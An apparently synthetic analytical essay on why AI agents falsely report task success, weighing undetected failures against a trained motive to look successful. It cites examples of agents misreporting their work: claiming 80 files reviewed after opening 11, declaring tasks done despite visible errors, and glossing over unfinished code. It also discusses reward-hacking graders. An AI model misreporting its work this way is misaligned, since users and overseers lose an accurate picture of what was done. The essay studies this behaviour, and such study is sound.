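# How undetected failures lead AI agents to overclaim success without a motive

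## False reports of success and the argument that they show a motive

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human supervision. The model writes a *tool call*, an instruction such as "open this file" or "run this test". A surrounding program executes the call and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. When the agent stops, it writes the user a final report on what it did and whether the task succeeded. Users who hand over hours of work often read only that report.

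Judging whether the report is true requires the record and the ground truth. The *record* is everything that entered the agent's context (the text the model can read as it works) during the task, including its tool calls and their results. *Ground truth* is the actual outcome, which researchers establish by an independent check. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), illustrates the difference between report and outcome with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

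Agents often report success when they have failed. Some researchers read these errors as a sign that the agent is trying to look successful. Another explanation is that failures are often harder to see than successes, so an agent with no such aim would also overclaim success. Two cases from 2026 point to different explanations.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' reports to real software developers, describes a database repair. A user's program was failing because it looked for tables that did not exist. The agent added calls to a routine that should have created the tables, and said that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine had discarded every chunk of SQL, the language of database commands,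 because each chunk began with a comment. The agent had inferred from its edit that the tables would exist, and only the user's check showed that they did not.

The other case comes from *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the magazine about a user who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through 80 files one by one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11 of them.

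That story is second-hand, but Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern under controlled conditions in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, each small enough to fit in the model's context, and counted a file as touched if a tool had returned even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in a further 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The team chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the percentages do not apply to agents' work in general.

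The database agent had seen no sign that its repair had failed. The file-review agent's own record contradicted its claim, because the record contained tool calls for only 11 of the 80 files.

### Overclaims, underclaims and motives

An *overclaim* is a report that says more was done or achieved than actually was. An *underclaim* says less, for instance by reporting failure after a success. Both cases above are overclaims, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. Smyth and colleagues also leave intent out of their definition, but they require that evidence in the agent's own context contradict the report. Their narrower definition covers the file review but excludes many cases in which an agent was simply mistaken about an outcome.

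A *false success* is an overclaim in which the agent says a task is complete when the state of the system shows it is not. Advani (2026) introduced the term in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. One example is an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of it.

A *motivated error* is an error whose direction depends on what the agent gains by appearing successful, with the evidence held fixed. Without that condition, the definition would include ordinary differences of opinion. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) points out that two agents with different prior beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same data and both be updating rationally. An agent whose repairs usually work may reasonably expect the next one to work too. A judgment is suspicious when it changes with the incentive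 while the evidence stays the same. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports an example that doesn't involve reports of success, in which language models given identical evidence of a risk shifted their severity ratings in the direction their business mandate favoured.

None of this requires conscious intent. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If graders gave better scores to reports that sounded successful, the model could acquire a habit of writing them without planning to deceive. Its errors would still lean towards claiming success because such reports had scored well. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) gives this idea some support. It found that reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning that looks genuine but reaches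 a predetermined conclusion.

Not every trained tendency is a motive, though. A model might learn from training that code which runs is usually correct. This is a belief, possibly a bad one, that the model would apply whether or not it stood to gain.

People also disagree about whether a habit counts as a motive. A LessWrong post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, describes agents' overselling as "reflex-like, not reward-pursuit-like". The behaviour persists even with users who plainly dislike it, whereas an agent seeking approval would adapt. Under the definition used here, a reflex still counts as a motive if rewards for looking successful produced it. But it would be hard to detect, because changing the stakes of a single task might not change the agent's reports.

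### The argument from the lean

The inference from false reports to a motive has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents' false reports lean towards success. Overclaims are common and underclaims are rare.
2. Mistakes without a motive would fall evenly on both sides.
3. So the lean shows a motive.

The premise that mistakes fall evenly is plausible only if "evenly" refers to rates, meaning that a false report is as likely after a failure as after a success. An agent that fails at 78 tasks out of 100 and misreports a tenth of its failures and a tenth of its successes will produce about eight overclaims and two underclaims, because it had more failures to misreport.

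There is good evidence that agents lean toward overclaiming success. Advani examined failed tasks in a customer-service benchmark and classified 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures as false successes. In a second benchmark, of personal-app tasks, agents had to record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failures that had such an entry. These figures cover only failed tasks, so they show that overclaims are frequent but not whether underclaims are rare.

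Studies that ask agents for estimates avoid this problem, because overestimates and underestimates both count towards the average. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. The surplus of failures cannot explain a gap that large. If the predictions were yes-or-no reports, an agent that misreported successes and failures at the same rate would have to misreport 98% of its tasks to claim success on 77% of them. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated space, found that all eight of its models generally overestimated how much of a task they had completed, even when they looked back after finishing.

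The second premise draws on a common intuition. A cashier who is merely careless will sometimes give too much change and sometimes too little, and if the customer always ends up short, people begin to suspect something other than carelessness. A technical relative of the idea appears in Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

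error = bias² + variance

A model has high bias if it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and high variance if its answers scatter. The paper associates failures dominated by bias with misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and failures dominated by variance with industrial accidents. It did not apply this method to success reports, and doing so would not show whether false reports have a motive. The method measures how consistent an error is, and an error can be consistent without a motive, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos light.

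### Greenblatt's case for apparent-success-seeking

Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the fullest case for a motive. Greenblatt uses the term *apparent-success-seeking* for an agent's tendency, across many kinds of task, to pursue the appearance of having done well, possibly to the detriment of other objectives. The observations come mostly from Greenblatt's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on tasks that were larger and harder to check than most users' tasks.

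Greenblatt argues partly from the reports' lean toward claiming success and partly from how they were written. After leaving a task unfinished, agents would produce long lists of what they had done, sometimes with check marks, and omit or play down what was missing (often the trickier parts). They almost never volunteered doubts about the quality of their work. When they did admit a failure, they tended to blame something outside their control.

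In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to async, a different style of execution. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but did not make the program use them. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

The most telling examples are those in which the agent could see the failure, because ignorance of the outcome explains them poorly. An agent setting up new computers ran an existing script, the script printed errors showing that it had failed, and the agent said that the task was done. On other tasks, Greenblatt required agents to write a fixed sentence before they could stop, saying that they had thoroughly completed the work and gone through a checklist. Agents sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false.

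Greenblatt thinks the main cause is the way graders score difficult tasks in reinforcement learning. When a grader cannot easily verify the work, a convincing report of unfinished work can score as well as a report of finished work, and takes less effort. Smyth and colleagues add that graders may score an honest admission of a gap below a false claim of completeness, in which case training would penalise honesty. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure, yet its later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Either the remedy did not extend to this kind of task, or bad grading was not the whole cause.

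Greenblatt calls the behaviour "misaligned" but attributes it to motivated reasoning and "subconscious" drives, meaning a patchwork of habits that did well in training, rather than to coherent hidden goals or deliberate sabotage. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and concedes that for many of the examples it is unclear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. Some may be innocent mistakes that more capable models would stop making. A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked how anyone could tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess it accurately. The lean towards success does not answer that question unless innocent mistakes would fall evenly in both directions, as the argument assumes.

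### Why innocent mistakes need not fall evenly

Mistakes overstate and understate success about equally only if failures are as easy to see as successes, and often they aren't. A proofreader who misses a misprint returns a page she believes is clean, but she seldom reports a misprint that isn't there. Nearly all her errors therefore make the page look better than it is, even if she has no motive to mislead.

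Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, apply this explanation to AI agents. They had a coding agent run parts of a fictional company through its business software and compared the company's database with the correct end state. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good or bad. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to "an asymmetry in the feedback profile of the environment". The software raised an error when the agent's code contained a wrong field name or a malformed request, but gave no feedback when the agent broke a company policy or chose a needlessly expensive plan. In one task, the agent had to buy only from American vendors, but it searched for words such as "American" or "Northern" in vendors' names instead of checking their addresses, and nothing alerted it to the mistake.

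Ivanov and colleagues also describe the pattern as a form of specification gaming, which means satisfying a measurable stand-in for the goal instead of the goal itself. They suggest that training on code taught the agent to treat a task as finished once the code runs. The overconfidence would then be a product of training, as Greenblatt holds, but it would come from a false belief about what success looks like rather than a drive to appear successful.

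Some failures are harder to notice than others, which also weakens one of Greenblatt's observations as evidence for a motive. Greenblatt found overselling mostly on tasks that are hard to check by program. Rewarding agents for appearing to succeed would produce that pattern, because graders are easiest to fool on such tasks. But the agent often can't easily verify its work on these tasks either. *EmbodiedMonitor* offers some tentative support for this explanation. Its models overestimated their progress more in the later stages of a task, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points, and the study suggests that this may be because verification becomes harder. An agent can safely report early on that almost nothing is finished, but later it has to establish both that its newest action worked and that its earlier results still hold.

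An agent can miss a failure in three ways. It may not run the check that would have revealed the failure, as in the database repair. A step may go wrong while the tool returns an ordinary-looking result. Or the outcome may occur where or when the agent's tools cannot observe it.

The failed setup script fits none of these descriptions, since its error messages were in the record. The 69 unopened files are harder to classify. Leaving a file unopened produces no error message, but the record contained everything needed to count the files the agent never opened.

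## How unequal evidence produces one-sided errors, and what it leaves unexplained

A small probability model shows how strongly an agent can lean towards claiming success even without a motive, and which false reports the model cannot explain.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*. As it works, it may see a sign of failure, such as an error message or a wrong number in a file. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the probability that it sees such a sign when the task has failed. The *false alarm rate*, *f*, is the probability that it sees one when the task has succeeded, for example because a faulty test rejects correct code. The agent reports failure if it sees such a sign and success otherwise, regardless of what it gains from either report.

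An overclaim occurs when the task fails and the agent sees no sign of it. An underclaim occurs when the task succeeds and the agent sees a false alarm. As shares of all tasks, the two errors are:

overclaims = (1 − p)(1 − d)

underclaims = pf

Take 1,000 tasks with p = 0.7, d = 0.4 and f = 0.02:

| | Agent sees a sign and reports failure | Agent sees no sign and reports success |
|---|---|---|
| 700 successes | 14 underclaims | 686 correct reports |
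| 300 failures | 120 correct reports | 180 overclaims |

The agent makes about 13 overclaims for every underclaim. It reports success on 866 tasks, although only 700 succeeded.

If d rises to 0.98, the agent makes 6 overclaims and still makes 14 underclaims. It misreports 2% of its failures and 2% of its successes, so underclaims outnumber overclaims only because it succeeds more often than it fails. A fair test of whether the agent leans either way therefore compares the share of failures that it reports as successes, 1 − d, with the share of successes that it reports as failures, f. Neither rate depends on how often the agent succeeds. The rates were 60% and 2% in the first example.

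*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates. Agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. An agent ended an attempt by calling a function that recorded whether it believed it had succeeded. A hidden program then checked the physical outcome, and the agent never saw the result.

| Agent | Overclaims among failures | Underclaims among successes |
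|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, in Codex CLI | 3 of 20 | 1 of 55 |
| Claude Opus 5, in the benchmark's own software | 13 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 11 of 41 | 1 of 34 |

Together, the agents overclaimed on 27% of failures and underclaimed on less than 2% of successes, so they were still more prone to overclaiming after accounting for how often they failed and succeeded. The 27% figure is probably too low, because in 32 of the 99 failures the agent ran out of budget before making any claim. Excluding those attempts, the overclaim rate is 40%.

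These agents detected about 60% of their failures only if they reported every failure they saw. An agent that conceals a failure adds one overclaim to the table, just as an agent that misses one does. The fair comparison corrects for the number of failures, but it cannot distinguish missed failures from concealed ones.

The overclaim rate on a task also varies by model. On one customer-service benchmark, Advani classified 13% of GPT-5.2's failures as false successes, compared with 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's. The environment seems to matter too. Nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks were false successes, but only 3% were in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also check the state of the system. A user who sees that the problem persists can tell the agent, which raises d. Advani cautions that the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

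### How much silence is worth

An agent that has seen no sign of failure still needs to decide how confident to be. Silence follows a share p(1 − f) of tasks that succeeded and a share (1 − p)(1 − d) that failed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of success given silence is:

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

In the example this is 686 out of 866, or 79%. Seeing no sign of failure raises the agent's confidence only from 70% to 79%, because the agent would also have seen none in 60% of its failures.

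If the agent wrongly believes it would notice 90% of its failures, then d = 0.9 in the formula, and silence makes it 96% confident that it succeeded. Its tasks and evidence are the same as before, so the extra confidence comes only from overestimating how many failures it would notice. This error is *neglect of silence*, which means treating the absence of a failure signal as stronger evidence of success than it is.

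*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a study of how people learn from absences, uses Bayesian inference to derive the general principle that what people should infer from an absence depends on how much they should have expected it. *The Epistemology of Absence-Based Inference* discusses a related idea from philosophy, Sanford Goldberg's notion of *epistemic coverage*. A source has epistemic coverage when, for most of the facts in question, it supplies evidence of a fact if and only if the fact is true. Here, good coverage of failures means that d is close to 1 and f is close to 0.

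The agent that Ivanov and colleagues tested on business software got good feedback when it sent malformed requests but poor feedback when it broke company policies. If it estimated d, the chance that a failure is detected, from the malformed requests and applied that estimate to the policies, it would treat the absence of an error as stronger evidence of success than it was, even with no motive to overclaim.

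### Average confidence is a stricter test

An agent is *calibrated* if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it is 80% confident of success, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Its average confidence then equals its success rate, even when its evidence is poor.

Poor evidence makes the agent's estimates less informative, but it doesn't raise their average. In the example, the agent gives 79% confidence to each of the 866 silent tasks, 686 of which succeeded, and 10% to each of the 134 tasks with a sign of failure, 14 of which succeeded. Its average confidence across all the tasks is exactly 70%, the same as the actual success rate. Changing d would divide the 700 successes differently between the two groups without changing their total. Even an agent that never saw a sign of failure would give every task 70%.

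Unseen failure therefore explains how an agent can report success on 87% of its tasks when 70% succeed, but not why it would state an average confidence of 87%. Neglecting silence can explain part of such a gap between confidence and success. The agent that believes d is 0.9 assigns 96% confidence to the silent tasks and 5% to the others, for an average of 84%.

A rational agent, however, need not be calibrated. Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, explains that a Bayesian must expect its average confidence to match the proportion of its claims that are true, because the expected number of truths is the sum of the probabilities it assigns. But an outsider who knows more may expect a different proportion. Dorst imagines an examiner who secretly removes every true statement from a quiz, which makes any sensible person who takes it look overconfident.

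Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast is certain that, in the long run, their average forecast and the actual frequency will converge. This holds for any set of cases, but only if they are chosen without looking at their outcomes. Average confidence on failed tasks alone therefore cannot show that an agent is miscalibrated.

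Agents in benchmarks also seldom learn how their earlier attempts turned out. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent judge who gets no such feedback expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if the judge regards them as independent. An agent's failures often aren't independent. For example, an agent that misunderstands a software library may fail at every task that uses the library.

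The most important exception for agents arises when a task is harder than they expected. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, model a person who has just taken a quiz and has only a rough impression of how it went. The person's best estimate of their score lies between that impression and what they expected beforehand. People who reason correctly will therefore overestimate their scores on surprisingly hard quizzes and underestimate them on surprisingly easy ones.

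The same thing can happen in the probability model. Suppose an agent is used to succeeding at 70% of its tasks, and researchers give it a set on which it succeeds at 22%. It knows that d is 0.4 and f is 0.02, but not that the tasks are harder. Its average confidence will be 57%. If d were 0.98, its average confidence would be only 26%, despite the same mistaken expectation, because it would see signs of failure on nearly every failed task. Unseen failures can therefore preserve an agent's existing overconfidence, though they do not create it by themselves.

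If an agent's average confidence exceeds its success rate, undetected failures are probably not the only cause. The agent may not allow for failures that leave no sign, may have formed its expectations on easier tasks, or may have a motive to overclaim.

### What a yes-or-no report hides

The agent that is 79% confident after silence and the one that is 96% confident both report "done", so their reports are identical across the 1,000 tasks even though only one of them is calibrated. Researchers can tell them apart only by asking for probabilities.

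*A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008) illustrates the same problem with drivers. A third of the drivers have an 80% chance of causing an accident in a given period, a third have a 40% chance, and a third never cause one. At first nobody knows which group they belong to. After one period, 60% of them have had no accident, and each of these drivers can calculate a 5/9 chance of being in the safest third. So 60% of drivers rationally consider themselves better than average. A survey that asked only for their ranking would make them look conceited. But if these drivers all said they were 90% sure of being in the safest third, they would be mistaken, because that would put more than half of all drivers in that third.

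A yes-or-no report also depends on how confident the agent must be before it says "done". Let an overclaim cost C₁ and an underclaim cost C₂. If the agent's confidence is q, saying "done" has an expected cost of (1 − q)C₁, and saying "failed" has an expected cost of qC₂. The first is smaller when:

q > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If overclaims and underclaims are equally bad, the threshold for reporting success is 50%, and the agent reports success unless it sees a sign of failure. If an overclaim is more than 3.8 times as bad as an underclaim, the threshold rises above 79%. The agent should then report failure even when it sees no sign of one, which in the example replaces 180 overclaims with 700 underclaims. If an overclaim is less than about 12% as bad as an underclaim, the threshold falls below 10%, and the agent will report success even after seeing a sign of failure.

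*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a fuller version of this rule for people who check AI-assisted work. It comes from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how observers tell a signal from noise. The checker should treat a statement as an error when the evidence is at least β* times as likely if the statement is wrong as if it is true:

β* = [Pr(true) / Pr(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

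The first ratio raises the bar when errors are rare. The second compares the stakes if the statement is true (the value V_CR of leaving it alone and the cost C_FA of wrongly changing it) with the stakes if it is wrong (the value V_H of catching the error and the cost C_M of missing it). If the stakes are equal, the bar for the agent in the example is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A sign of failure is 20 times as likely after a failure as after a success, so the agent should report failure when it sees one. Seeing no sign is only 0.6 times as likely after a failure as after a success, so the agent should then report success.

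A motive would enter the model through the agent's threshold for saying "done". Training that penalised honest admissions of failure could lower that threshold, and the extra overclaims would then be motivated errors. A low threshold can have other causes, though. Some users would rather check a doubtful result than have the agent discard a good one, and an agent that served them well would also have a low threshold.

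The threshold also matters for *visible failures*, which leave an explicit sign, such as an error message, in the agent's record. If the agent still claims success, as in the report on the failed setup script, unseen failure can't explain the claim. The agent either misread the errors, overlooked them, or said "done" despite them. Unseen failure also can't explain any other report that the agent's own record contradicts.

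*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that reading the evidence and setting the threshold are separate in language models. The researchers asked 44 models whether it was wise to use a certain tool in a certain situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They measured each model's *sensitivity*, or how strongly its answers followed the evidence, and its *criterion*, or how much evidence it needed before saying yes. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B were the same size but had criteria on opposite sides of the correct boundary. The researchers also moved the criterion in some models, without a significant change in sensitivity, by adjusting the models' internal activity and then training them to imitate the adjusted versions.

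The study shows that training can change how readily a model says yes without much changing how well it interprets the evidence. It doesn't show that models lean towards claiming success, because the questions were about whether to act and most of the models said yes too rarely. When Dong and colleagues reversed the question so that "no" meant "act", they found that four of the models had mostly been favouring the word "no", regardless of its meaning.

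Agents that must finish with a report may have another reason to claim success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, found many false reports of success from agents that had made no progress. These agents might have misjudged the situation or used the report as their default way of ending the task, and the study's data fit both explanations. Some agents made the opposite mistake. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported success and mostly kept moving around instead.

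The options an agent is given also affect whether it acts on evidence of a failure. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools sometimes returned wrong data without an error. When a warning accompanied a suspect result, the agents' stated confidence fell and many mentioned the warning. But most did not act even on a test showing that the result had to be wrong, unless the researchers had told them they could decline to answer. Someone who saw only the final answers would have concluded that these agents had noticed nothing.

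### Estimates before and after the work

The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected in February 2026 are more informative than yes-or-no reports because average confidence is the stricter test. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding software changes that average 107 lines across four files. Separate agents running on the same models then estimated the probability of success.

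One group of these agents made its estimates before the work began, from the task description and the existing code. Another group reviewed the finished change. Both could read files but not run code, so they never saw test results. A third group also reviewed the finished change, but was told to look for bugs first.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
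|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates exceed the success rates by 20 to 77 percentage points, and no value of d can produce such gaps in a calibrated agent. High estimates for failed tasks were also proportionally more common than low estimates for successful ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

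Neglect of silence could in principle explain the Gemini reviewers' average of 77%. Suppose a reviewer started from the fact that 22% of the changes worked, saw no sign of failure in any, and assumed it could spot about 92% of failures by reading. It would then arrive at 77%. That assumption would be a serious misjudgment for a reviewer that can't run the code, but not an absurd one.

The estimates the agents made before starting work count against this explanation. They were already far too high, even though there was no outcome yet and so the agents could not have been mistaking a lack of visible errors for success. Seeing the finished change raised the GPT agents' average by only three points and lowered the other two averages, so most of the overconfidence must have had another cause. The agents may have formed their expectations on easier tasks, as in Moore and Healy's account, or assumed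 the task was easy because they saw no obvious obstacles in the code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that Gemini's average of 99% reflects a reluctance to express uncertainty.

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before the work, the scores were 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. After it, they were 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. The differences are not statistically significant, but the scores were lower after the work for all three models, even though the later reviewers had more information.

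In the probability model, scores near 0.5 mean that a reviewer is almost as likely to see a sign of failure in good work as in bad. With such weak evidence, a calibrated reviewer would give every change an estimate close to the true success rate, and would do no worse than it had before seeing the change. Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible-looking change may have distracted the reviewers from how difficult the task was. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work because it doubted that anyone could find the right name for a browser setting. After the work, a reviewer saw a tidy implementation and raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

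If that explanation is right, the reviewers gave too much weight to the absence of signs of failure and also treated neat code as evidence of success, though a failed attempt can look just as neat. To represent this, the model would need a second kind of signal that seems to favour success but appears about equally often after success and failure.

A motive is harder to fit to this design than to an ordinary final report. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar overconfidence in its own agents and attributed it to an incentive to justify an action, rather than criticise it, after committing to it. The paper cites Kaddour and colleagues as a matching result, but the estimating agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study had not committed to anything. The first group was predicting work that had not begun, and the reviewers were judging another agent's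 change.

The team also used 25 tasks to test whether reviewers favoured their own model's changes. GPT rated its own model's changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. GPT's preference may have been partly deserved, because it succeeded more often over the full set of tasks. The reviewers were overconfident in every pairing, so an incentive to defend one's own work cannot be the main cause. Training could still have given the models a general habit of sounding optimistic.

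The instruction to look for bugs lowered all three models' estimates. GPT's fell by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, which resembles a change of threshold more than better use of the evidence. Gemini's and Claude's fell more for failures, as they should, but the difference was not statistically significant. This did not test for a motive either, because the evidence did not stay fixed when the instruction changed what the agents looked for and they took nearly twice as many steps.

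Estimates made during the work can also be too low. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, ten points below its true success rate. It fell about as much on tasks that later succeeded as on those that failed. The agents seem to have treated the normal disorder of unfinished work as a sign of failure. So misread evidence can make an agent too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, whereas a constant drive to appear successful would not predict the pessimism.

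### When the state of the task is hard to verify

Unlike Kaddour's reviewers, the agents in *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) could watch their work succeed or fail. Eight models each attempted 100 household tasks in a simulated home, such as finding some bread and eating it. In every round, the agent received a picture from its own viewpoint and a written description of its state and the objects it could see. It then listed the requirements it had met so far, judged whether its last action had helped, and predicted which requirements it would meet by the end. It gave a confidence for each answer.

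The researchers also made some actions go wrong, so that a door might not open or the agent might drop an object. About half of the runs contained at least one such disturbance. These were *silent failures*, meaning that they left no explicit sign, such as an error message, in the record. In most cases, however, the agent could see the effect in the next picture and description.

If the team is right that verification becomes harder in the later stages of a task, the growing overestimates of progress correspond to a fall in d. The agent's list of met requirements gives a yes-or-no report on each one, so even a calibrated agent could overestimate its progress. But a calibrated agent would also lower its confidence in the lists to match their accuracy. In the late stage, the average confidence of all eight models exceeded their accuracy, so undetected failures again explain only part of the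 overestimates.

The study did not vary the difficulty of verification separately from the stage of the task, so the team's suggestion remains untested. The suggestion also doesn't imply that harder tasks produce more false claims, because a hard task can fail in obvious ways. In Advani's personal-app tasks, false successes fell from 88% of failures at the easiest level to 70% at the hardest.

Many of the mistakes in *EmbodiedMonitor* had little to do with missing evidence. In a task that required an agent to wash its face and eat bread, the agent picked up an eggplant, ate it, and reported progress with 96% confidence. In another case, the bread fell to the floor, and the agent inferred from its empty hand that it had finished eating, although the bread was in view and its hunger had not changed. The information was available in both cases, but in the model they still count as cases where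 the agent "saw no sign", so d depends on how well an agent interprets its surroundings as well as on what they reveal.

By contrast, the agents' predictions of the final outcome became more accurate as they worked. All eight models expected nearly complete success before starting, then lowered their predictions towards the actual result. Their judgments after finishing were still too high, but more accurate than their initial forecasts. An agent that starts out over-optimistic should behave this way when it receives useful evidence. Kaddour's reviewers showed no such improvement in telling successes from failures, perhaps because reading a change without running it reveals much less than watching a task as it progresses.

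*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives some support to the same conclusion. It found that agents' predictions of their own scores on long, specialised tasks were too high on average. More information about the task reduced the overestimate, while more reasoning had virtually no effect. If the agents were calibrated, extra information would make individual predictions more precise without changing their average. The average fell, which suggests that the information corrected a mistaken expectation.

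In *EmbodiedMonitor*, all eight models generally became less confident in their predictions of the outcome when an action returned an explicit error, such as when the agent could not reach its destination. They became more confident after reporting progress, even when the progress was false, though false progress raised their confidence less. The agents were responding to evidence, but not nearly enough to bring their confidence into line with the results.

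## Silent errors and hidden outcomes: experiments that vary what the agent can see

Unlike *EmbodiedMonitor*, some studies have directly varied what agents can see. They use *fault injection*, an engineering technique for making part of a system fail on purpose. Software between the agent and its tools makes a chosen tool call go wrong in a chosen way. With the same model and task, the agent might get an error message in one run and a wrong number that looks normal in another.

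If agents overclaim because they miss failures, they should do so mostly after silent failures. The pattern is harder to predict if they overclaim because they want to look successful. A reckless agent would also overclaim after visible failures, but a more careful one might conceal only the failures that others were unlikely to notice, which are often the silent ones. More overclaiming after silent failures than visible ones therefore favours the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

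### A calculator that gives wrong answers

An early experiment of this kind used a broken calculator. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a wrong calculator output and no error message. The team had changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47% below what they achieved without a calculator.

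The models seem to have given wrong answers because they trusted the tool. A motive to look successful does not explain these errors well, since correct answers would have looked just as good and the models could often work them out themselves.

A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped some models a lot. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when it also reasoned step by step. In a second test, Sun and colleagues asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was correct in half of the 600 cases. The warnings led the smaller models to reject many correct outputs as well as wrong ones. In the probability model, this means the warnings raised both the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f. A test with only wrong outputs would have shown only the rise in d.

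The second test also showed that detection depends on how wrong an error looks. The models' rejections followed the number of altered characters much more closely than the numerical size of the error, and dropped sharply when the answer was above a million. So a model's d varies with the error, even among errors that arrive without a warning.

### Errors in the middle of a task

The models' task in that second test was to judge a tool's output, but an agent has to notice a bad result while doing another task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. It covered six models, two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

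In each trial with a fault, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways. Three produced an explicit error: the tool timed out, was missing, or rejected the call because one of its inputs had been renamed. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% away from the true one or a list with an item missing. Later calls worked normally. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, excluding those in which the planned fault never occurred.

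| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A normal result | 306 | 26.8% |

The three explicit errors called for different responses (trying again, finding another tool, rewriting the call), yet agents detected them at rates within one percentage point of each other. This suggests that the error message mattered more for detection than the kind of fault. Timeouts and wrong values make the fairest comparison because both usually occurred at the second step. Agents treated 91.6% of the timeouts as problems, compared with 58.8% of the wrong values.

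In the last row of the table, agents raised a problem in 27% of trials even though nothing was wrong. If they would have done so at the same rate in the other trials, for unrelated reasons, then they caught only about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the explicit errors. The 27% rate is also weak evidence against a general drive to appear successful, since agents with that drive would have little reason to raise so many problems when nothing was wrong. The evidence is weak because a remark in the middle of a task does less to make an agent look unsuccessful than an admission of failure at the end.

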